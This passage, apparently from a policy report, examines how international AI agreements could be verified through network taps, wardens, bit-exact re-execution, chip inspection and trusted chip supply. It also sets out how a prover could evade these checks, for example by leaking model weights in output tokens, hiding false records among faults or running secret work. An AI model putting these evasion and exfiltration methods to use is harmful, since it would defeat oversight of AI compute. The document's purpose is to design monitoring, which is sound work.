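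The prover fails the check if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work, but a technical fault could also be the cause. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. The prover could program its computer to disagree whenever a verdict would be damaging, though repeated disagreements would look suspicious. The third computer could help resolve the disagreement, but only if each side trusts its owner not to favour the other side.

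The room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre because the verifier's computer handles the prover's models and customer data there. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A computer designed to leak data could send out one bit with each fault it caused, and an encryption key is often only 256 bits long. He proposes that the two sides agree on a number of faults above which they would investigate. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so guarding it this closely is more practical than doing the same for a whole data centre.

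### Getting exactly the same answer

This kind of checking works best if re-running a computation gives exactly the recorded result, but AI chips often seem to give different results when they repeat a computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a verifier may be unable to reproduce even an honest prover's work, because the result can depend on the model of chip and on the chip's random behaviour.

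Much of the variation comes from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An accelerator adds up millions of numbers in parallel, and different software or a different chip may add them in a different order.

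A verifier could accept small differences, but a dishonest prover could then hide information by choosing among answers that all pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with good statistical checks, each token could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. They still expect this to be by far the largest leak remaining once the warden is in place.

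Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that exact repetition is possible if the prover records five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights of the AI model
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chip processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes while the system is running, and it adds just one number per step to the record.

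He tested this on rented Nvidia chips with two widely used programs for running language models. When all five stayed the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on different chips of the same model. The exceptions were routines in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Some compressed language models use such routines. Switching one of these language models to a different routine made its results repeatable.

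He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. In one test on a four-billion-parameter model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values that he compared. *Hawkeye* (2026) provides smaller-scale, independent evidence. Its simulators, which also run on ordinary processors, exactly matched Nvidia's hardware in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

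These results make exact checking look feasible, but the largest AI models are harder to check. Most of them use only part of the network for each token, and Cankaya's program doesn't yet imitate that design. However, nearly all the models of this type that he ran gave identical results when he reran them on the same hardware. The program also covers only Nvidia chips, so an American verifier would need a similar program for Huawei's Ascend chips to check a Chinese data centre this way.

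### How much hardware re-execution needs

Earlier sections described re-execution as the monitoring task that most needs fast chips, because a verifier who re-runs a fixed share of a site's work needs more fast chips as the site grows. Cankaya would check a fixed number of records instead. As with samples of finished chips, the chance of catching a false record depends on the number of records checked and the share that are false, not on the size of the site.

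In his example, the verifier checks 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so the total is

2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Three modern server processors could do this in a day. Imitating an accelerator's rounding might take ten times as much work, which would require about 30 processors. If one record in 1,000 were false, the daily check would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. A plan with ten times as many requests, each 100,000 tokens long, would require about 2,750 processors.

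At a site with 200,000 accelerators, one record in 1,000 represents the work of about 200 accelerators, which might be enough to matter. But evidence accumulates, and after a month of checks that found no false records, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one record in 32,000 was false, or the work of about six accelerators.

Cankaya based the estimate on a processor that TSMC makes on a 3 nm process for the American company AMD. By his standard, China couldn't trust it and would have to use slower Chinese processors. If these were a fifth as fast, China would need about 150 instead of 30, which is affordable. So each side could probably do this task without the other's accelerators.

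### Using a fast chip without trusting it

Ordinary processors would be too slow if the verifier wanted quick answers or had to repeat parts of a large training run. For such cases, Cankaya divides the work between a small trusted controller and a fast chip that the verifier doesn't trust. A Chinese verifier at an American site could, for example, connect a Chinese-made controller to an Nvidia accelerator.

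The controller gives the accelerator the inputs of the recorded computation but withholds the recorded answer, so a dishonest accelerator can't copy it. The accelerator does the computation and returns its answer, and the controller compares it with the recorded one. The controller only has to pass on data and compare numbers, so engineers could make it on an older node and keep it simple enough to check thoroughly. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research design in which a small trusted device checks the work of an untrusted processor. The code describing the small device's circuits was only 3,543 lines long.

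Withholding the answer doesn't help if the accelerators in the data centre and the one in the isolated room share the same hidden modification. If a certain input made every chip of that model produce the same wrong answer, the re-run would reproduce the error and the controller would find a perfect match. The verifier could guard against this by also re-running some of the records on its own processors, with a program that imitates how the accelerator is supposed to round. It could then use the isolated accelerator to save time without having to trust it.

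As an alternative, Cankaya proposes that the prover supply zero-knowledge proofs, so that the verifier's computers never handle the prover's data. At the speed of the zkLLM system described earlier, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of the work broke the rules. But current proofs use whole numbers and don't reproduce an accelerator's rounding. Nobody has yet combined such a proof with exact imitation of the chip.

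*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that also avoids trusting the other side's hardware. It considers two more ways to keep the data confidential: the prover could re-run the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could re-run it inside one that the prover controls.

### What has been built

So far, Cankaya and colleagues have tested their tap and warden only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A large data centre's outgoing traffic, estimated earlier at 400 gigabits per second, would be about 10,000 times that. The simulation shows that the steps work together, but it is weak evidence of how fast or secure a real device would be.

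Most of the parts already exist separately. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch that could keep up with a 100-gigabit link. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve hashing circuits could process 410 gigabits per second while using 13 percent of a reprogrammable chip that costs about $4,000. But the owners of the existing systems trust their own equipment. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden built directly into the circuits of a reprogrammable chip, and nobody has built one yet.

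Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes separate engineering work on a hashing device behind a network tap, including which parts of a packet to hash. No hardware trial of the whole system appears to have been published by late 2026. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, using one server to run a model, one tap, and a second server to check the results. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

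### Are the cost and time targets realistic?

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. A site with 100,000 B300 accelerators contains about $4 billion worth of chips, so the 1 percent target would allow $40 million. The disks in the example above would cost roughly $26 million. If the isolated room held three racks of 72 accelerators, at $40,000 per accelerator, they would add about $9 million. The computing equipment could therefore meet the 1 percent target. Guards, shielding and security testing would cost extra, and nobody has published a good estimate for them, but the 10 percent target would allow $360 million beyond the first $40 million.

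He also wants states to be able to install the system in weeks or months, using parts already on the market. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because each side must trust its own tap, including the fast receivers, which he estimates take years to secure. A state could start with ordinary commercial parts, but it would then be relying on chips that fail his test.

Slower links could make this easier. To monitor language models in use, Cankaya would draw the boundary around groups of a few hundred accelerators instead of the whole building. At the earlier estimate of 2,000 tokens per second per chip and 250 bytes per token, 300 accelerators would send about 1.2 gigabits per second. An older 10-gigabit link, with a much simpler receiver, could carry that easily. It could also load a one-terabyte model into the group in about 13 minutes. A large site would need hundreds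 of these taps, but each could use older, simpler chips.

### Training and traffic inside a cluster

A large training run doesn't fit inside such a small boundary, because thousands of accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results. According to Cankaya, the verifier could either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap a random sample of the fast links inside it.

Re-execution takes much more computation when the boundary surrounds the whole cluster. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can restart it after a failure. If 100,000 accelerators save their progress every hour, re-running the work between two saves takes 100,000 accelerator-hours. A rack of 72 similar chips in the isolated room would need about 58 days to do this. The prover could record more intermediate results to let the verifier check a much smaller piece of the work, but the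 two sides would have to agree on what to record and make sure the records were genuine.

Some newer training methods divide the accelerators into groups that work separately and exchange results only occasionally. The same rack could re-run an hour's work by a group of 1,000 accelerators in about 14 hours. But these methods also make it easier to spread a secret training run over several small sites.

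Training is also harder to repeat exactly, because some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, including in steps that a finished model doesn't use to answer questions. Cankaya notes that repeatable alternatives exist and that some leading developers already prefer them because they make problems easier to trace. He has not yet tested his method on training.

Tapping the links inside the cluster raises other difficulties. A splitter diverts some of the light, and it is not yet clear how well the fastest links would work with the rest. Amodo is studying this. Many of the shortest links, including those inside Nvidia's 72-chip racks, use copper cables, which an optical splitter cannot copy. The data on these links is also just long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret without a record of the computation they belong to.

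### Hidden work and hidden data centres

The tap and warden limit what can leave a data centre much more than what can enter. A message to a language model can contain almost anything, so someone outside could hide instructions in ordinary-looking requests. The accelerators could then do secret work, as long as the results stayed inside or were small enough to leave undetected.

Some information will probably always leak out, such as through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya thinks that defenders can realistically keep these leaks below about a thousand bits per second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text would take less than half a minute. The system is therefore much better at stopping the theft of a model or the secret sale of AI services than at stopping a computation whose useful result is a short answer.

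The verifier could look for secret work that produces little traffic by checking whether the declared work accounts for the time and memory that the accelerators used. Idle time alone wouldn't prove anything, since demand for AI services rises and falls. The verifier could also occasionally clear out any hidden programs by filling all the memory in a group of accelerators with random data. It would then ask for randomly chosen pieces of that data. If a hidden program still occupied part of the memory, some of the data would be missing. Filling the group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state disks would take hours. Amodo has begun early experiments with this method.

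None of this works at a data centre the verifier doesn't know about, so the system still depends on a very accurate count of the world's accelerators. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of the accelerators that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, a state could fill a secret data centre with 59,000 chips.

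## What the disagreement depends on

Most people working on these proposals agree about what current technology can do. They disagree about how much cheating an agreement could survive, whether each state can supply itself with advanced chips it trusts, and how soon anyone will want such an agreement.

### How many altered chips would defeat an agreement?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a state wants to complete one secretly in 90 days. An Nvidia B300 can theoretically do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If each chip reached 40 percent of that, the state would need about 6,400 of them. If those 6,400 were altered chips in a batch of 100,000, a verifier that tested 50 chips at random would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one altered chip.

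The state could spread the chips over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. But the state would still need the same number of altered chips.

At the other extreme, a single altered chip might be able to read an AI company's secrets and send them out, and the same sample of 50 would have a 0.05 percent chance of including it. The likely culprit also differs, since a state hiding a training run benefits from altered chips in its own data centres, while a spy benefits from them in somebody else's. The verifier worries more about hidden training runs and the prover more about spying, and both have to be satisfied before they sign.

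Many violations fall in between. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a rack of 72 accelerators could run about 2,900 AI agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. That might be enough for a serious hacking or influence campaign. If the rack's chips were the only altered ones among 100,000, a sample of 300 would have only a 19 percent chance of including at least one.

Cankaya leaves open what scale of evasion would matter and asks whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs. The answer will change as algorithms improve. If they cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds each year, a run that takes 6,400 chips now would take about 700 in two years.

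To settle this, researchers would have to estimate the smallest useful violation of each proposed rule. They could carry out a banned activity at several scales in a controlled setting and find the scale at which it starts to give an advantage. Random inspection can work even with imperfect microscopes if a violator needs thousands of altered chips. If one chip is enough, inspecting samples is nearly useless, and the agreement has to keep untrusted chips away from secrets or prevent them from communicating.

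### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

Making cheating too risky may be enough for a verifier, even if cheating remains possible. Aumann and Lindell (2010) formalized this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had usually assumed either a malicious party, which will do anything, or a semi-honest one, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught.

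The deterrence factor, ε, measures protection on a scale from 0 to 1. If a cheating strategy succeeds with probability p, the honest side must catch it with probability at least ε × p. With ε = 1/2, for example, a strategy that works 80 percent of the time must have at least a 40 percent chance of being caught.

In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the program that the two want to run together. The other party opens all but one, chosen at random, and checks them before using the last. If one copy in ten is rigged, it escapes only if it is the one left closed, so the other party catches it nine times out of ten. The parties also split each input into random pieces to block a different kind of cheating. With ℓ copies and m pieces,

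ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three pieces give 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. Discarding nine copies of a program wastes little, but destroying nine chips for every one used might be acceptable only for a few network taps, not for accelerators.

Cankaya applies the model to treaties with the rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a state, and exposure would cost it $40 billion in sanctions and lost cooperation. The verifier then needs a detection chance above 25 percent (10/40). If 6,400 of 100,000 chips were altered and the examination never missed an alteration, examining five chips would be enough. If a single altered chip could bring the same gain, the verifier would have to destroy 25,000 chips, worth $1 billion at $40,000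 each.

The rule assumes that a cheater keeps the gain even when caught. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger version in which a caught cheater learns nothing. If q is the chance of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the gain, cheating then fails to pay when

q × C > (1 − q) × G

In the example, this lowers the required chance of detection from 25 to 20 percent. A state may lose most of the benefit if inspectors stop its training run halfway, but it keeps the benefit if it has already copied a rival's AI model.

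Cheating that must continue for a long time is easier to deter, because a 5 percent chance of detection each month adds up to 46 percent over a year. But Cankaya points out that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the verification system and use only the attacks that work. Each attack would still have to get past every layer of the real system at once.

The model also has a limit that better inspection can't remove. Even a state that is sure to be caught won't be deterred if it can keep what it gained and the gain outweighs the consequences of exposure. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage might accept any sanction. An agreement would then need to detect preparations early enough for the other side to respond.

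### Faults that look like cheating

Deterrence works only if the verifier can tell what it has detected. When a re-run computation doesn't match its record, the prover may have lied, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

The verifier in his earlier example checks 3,200 records a day, or about 1.2 million a year. If accidental faults spoil one record in 100,000, it will find about 12 mismatches a year, and investigators can look into each one. If faults spoil one record in 1,000, it will find about three mismatches a day, and investigators will probably start to treat them as routine.

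A cheating prover could hide false records among those faults. If it falsified records as often as faults occurred, the number of mismatches would double, but the verifier would notice only if it already knew the normal rate. At a site with 200,000 accelerators, a fault rate of one record in 100,000 could hide the work of two accelerators, and a rate of one in 1,000 could hide the work of 200.

Frequent false alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because a state suffers the consequences of exposure only if its rival acts on the evidence. In the $10 billion example, a 50 percent chance of detection gives an expected cost of $20 billion, which is enough to deter cheating. If the verifier dismisses two out of three mismatches as faults, the expected cost falls to $6.7 billion, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. But a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the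 agreement, and Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs.

He proposes extensive testing to learn which false alarms are typical, and an agreed series of steps in which the prover gradually discloses more until the two sides can settle on a cause. He doesn't specify the steps. Repeating the check on different hardware would reveal a fault in the checking equipment. A fault in the original computation is harder to recognise, but random faults should be spread across the site, while cheating would probably cluster in certain machines, customers or hours.

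Chip inspection has the same problem, because it also produces many false alarms and a maker could blame a real alteration on a manufacturing defect.

A long trial at a working data centre could show how serious the problem is. The operator would first run honestly for several months to establish the normal fault rate. A red team would then falsify some records. Investigators would try to tell the falsified records from ordinary faults without knowing which records had been changed.

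### Where the most advanced chips come from

Comparing results from each side's own chips, as Cankaya proposes, works only if each side has chips it trusts. At the end of 2026, the main producing countries are in very different positions:

| Country | Most advanced logic process in volume production | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's 2 nm generation | A16, then A14 in 2028 |
| South Korea | Samsung's 2 nm generation | improved 2 nm versions |
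| United States | Intel 18A; TSMC's N4 at its Arizona site | TSMC's N3 in Arizona in 2027 |
| Japan | 12 nm class, at a TSMC subsidiary | Rapidus's 2 nm process, planned for 2027 |
| China | SMIC's N+3, in the 5–7 nm class | higher output; its own lithography machines |

Samsung began mass production of 2 nm chips in late 2025. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with backing from the Japanese government and large Japanese firms, showed working 2 nm transistors from its pilot line in Hokkaido in July 2025. It has not yet shown that it can make them in volume.

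One of the United States' two sources of leading-edge chips is Intel, which makes 18A chips in its own American fabs. *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a figure of up to 15,000 wafers a month at Intel's two sites. The yield had reached 70 percent by November, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). Intel's laptop processors use much smaller dies than accelerators do, so its yield on accelerator-sized dies would be lower. Intel also signed its first outside 18A customer that month, an unnamed company that will use a version called 18A-P, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026).

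TSMC's plans for its Arizona site are larger, but the process technology there is further behind. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) says the site's third fab should make 2 nm and A16 chips by the end of the decade. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC moved the start of 3 nm production at the second fab up to the third quarter of 2027. The whole plan would cost $265 billion. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond would eventually be in Arizona.

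However, a finished wafer still needs packaging to become an accelerator, and TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Coleman's panel also thought packaging was one of the stages at which an adversary was most likely to alter an American military chip.

### China's supply

SMIC makes its N+3 chips without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made this way and reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that the process was significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. But a SemiAnalysis teardown found SMIC's density on a par with processes that use EUV, although Tom's Hardware did not think this made N+3 competitive with Intel's 18A or TSMC's 2 and 3 nm processes.

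TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) predicted that yields would be too low for large accelerators. Huawei has still used N+3 for its Ascend 950, but its dies are only about 400 mm². TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Chinese plan to raise output from fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, to 100,000 within one or two years. A second foundry group, Hua Hong, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

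Lithography machines may hold this expansion back. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), China has started to produce its own machines of the older deep-ultraviolet type, but only about five a year. ASML makes 130 a year.

EUV machines are further off. A prototype in Shenzhen produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. Asia Times, citing Reuters, reported that the official target for chip production is 2028 but that 2030 is more realistic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported that a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source of just over 15 watts in October 2026. ASML's production machines use several hundred watts. The start-up expects to commercialise its light source in three to five years. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*,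 doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade.

China may not need leading-edge chips for verification. Cankaya's isolated room might hold about three racks of 72 accelerators each, which would contain 432 dies at two per accelerator. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², so nine wafers would supply the room even if only 35 percent of the dies worked. Slower chips would matter more for checking training. A rack that would take 58 days to repeat an hour's work by a very large cluster would take about 290 days if its chips were a fifth as fast.

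### How a state tries to trust its own supply

Making a chip domestically doesn't by itself make it trustworthy. The US Department of Defense set up its Trusted Foundry programme in the early 2000s, when commercial chipmaking was moving to Asia. It paid IBM for guaranteed access to the company's American fabs, and later accredited other firms for design, masks, packaging and testing. Accredited suppliers must keep a chain of custody, prevent tampering and protect the design from theft.

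The programme's dependence on IBM became a problem in 2015, when IBM handed its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The department had to arrange continued access with the new owner. Three years later, GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7 nm process because of the cost, which left the United States with a trusted supplier that could no longer make the most advanced chips.

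Secure Enclave is an attempt to fill that gap. Under this program, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in September 2024 to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips for defence and intelligence. A year later the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paid for partly with the Secure Enclave money. Few details of the security arrangements are public. Intel designs, fabricates and packages chips and makes masks, so fewer companies have to be trusted than in a supply chain of separate firms. But it still buys EUV machines from the Netherlands and many materials from Japan.

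Taken strictly, Cankaya's rule that a state can trust only domestically made chips would exclude almost every advanced chip, because no country makes all the necessary machines, software and materials itself. SMIC, for example, uses many imported machines. States already accept less than complete self-sufficiency when they have to. Cankaya mentions that air-defence networks use reprogrammable chips with specially protected supply chains.

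### Is a foreign company's fab on home soil enough?

The host state of a foreign-owned fab can send inspectors, vet employees, watch shipments and take over the building in an emergency. It can also require the company to hand over production data for outside analysis. The American pilot described earlier showed that this is workable when the foundry cooperates.

But the company knows far more about the process than any inspector does. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and brings them to Arizona, so a harmful recipe or piece of software could come with them. TSMC's chief executive, asked in October about using capacity at Elon Musk's Terafab fab project, said various forms of cooperation were possible but TSMC would have to operate the fab.

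This is probably a tolerable risk for the United States, since Taiwan depends on American support and TSMC would lose most of its business if customers found a hidden modification. The fab would be adequate for making many of the chips in a verification system, especially if the state compared them with chips from Intel, because a modification would then have to be in both to escape detection. A domestic company with an older process may be the better choice for a tap or controller that must work correctly on its own. China has fewer options because no foreign company will run a leading-edge fab there.

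Tests could replace some of this judgement. A host government could ask the fab's foreign operator to make a few secret changes to test wafers, then see whether the government's own inspectors and analysts found them. Each state could also try to build one complete tap from chips it trusts, including the fast optical receivers. If states could not obtain those receivers, Cankaya's design would have to rely on slower links.

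### How long each response would take

Few of the published lead times come from experience, and they measure different things:

| Response | Published lead time | Covers accelerators already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips in data centres | could start at once, given access | yes |
| Network taps made from commercial parts | weeks or months, as a target | yes |
| Fast receivers with a secured supply chain | years | yes, once installed |
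| A flexHEG guard added to existing chips | under two years to design and test | yes, once fitted |
| New features in the accelerator itself | years | no |
| Ansari's priority mechanisms | 18 months to four years, then four more to deploy widely | some of them |
| A leading-edge fab | about four and a half years for TSMC's first in Arizona | no |

The figure for commercial taps is Cankaya's requirement for a good system, and nobody has measured how long an installation takes. The flexHEG figure is a November 2024 estimate from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for one version of the design. If a technician could fit 20 guards a day, fitting them to the 5.9 million accelerators that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 would take about 1,200 technicians a year.

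Adding a feature to the accelerator requires a new chip. Designers generally need more than two years to get a change to the die into a product, while new firmware can take a month or two. How quickly the new chips then replace the old ones depends on how fast sales of computing power grow. If the computing power sold doubled every year, then after one year chips with the feature would make up half of all the computing power ever sold, and after three years they would make up seven eighths. An agreement that froze production would slow this replacement and keep the old chips important for longer.

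Timing an installation at one working data centre would cost little compared with any of these programmes, and it would replace the least certain figure in the table with a measurement.

### An agreement in one year, three years or ten

If states want an agreement within a year, they have to work with the chips they already have. They could count chips, guard buildings and install taps made from commercial parts, accepting that a sophisticated rival might have compromised some of them. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else.

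Such a group needs about 64 megabytes a second to send out text, if each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 250 bytes. At that rate, sending one update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take more than four hours, while ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds or minutes. Inspectors could check the cables without trusting any chip inside the group. Training methods that exchange updates rarely would weaken this limit, and the limit would not stop a banned use of an approved model.

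With three years, flexHEG guards and properly secured taps become realistic if someone pays for the work at the start. The two sides could jointly make small security chips on an older process and spend a year or more trying to break them. A designer that agreed in early 2027 to add an interlock to its accelerators might ship the first accelerators with one in 2029, too late for most of the chips the agreement would cover. The United States would have 3 nm production in Arizona and Intel's fabs, while China would probably still depend on SMIC's current methods.

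Ten years would be enough to build a shared fab, or to design accelerators from the start so that they can be inspected. It might also be enough for China to develop EUV machines, which would remove much of its reason to accept foreign engineers in return for better chips. Monitoring production would become harder as the number of fabs grew. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects, according to the October call, and Chinese, Japanese and American competitors are adding their own. States that expect to need fab monitoring in the 2030s therefore have a reason to negotiate access while only a few companies can make the chips.
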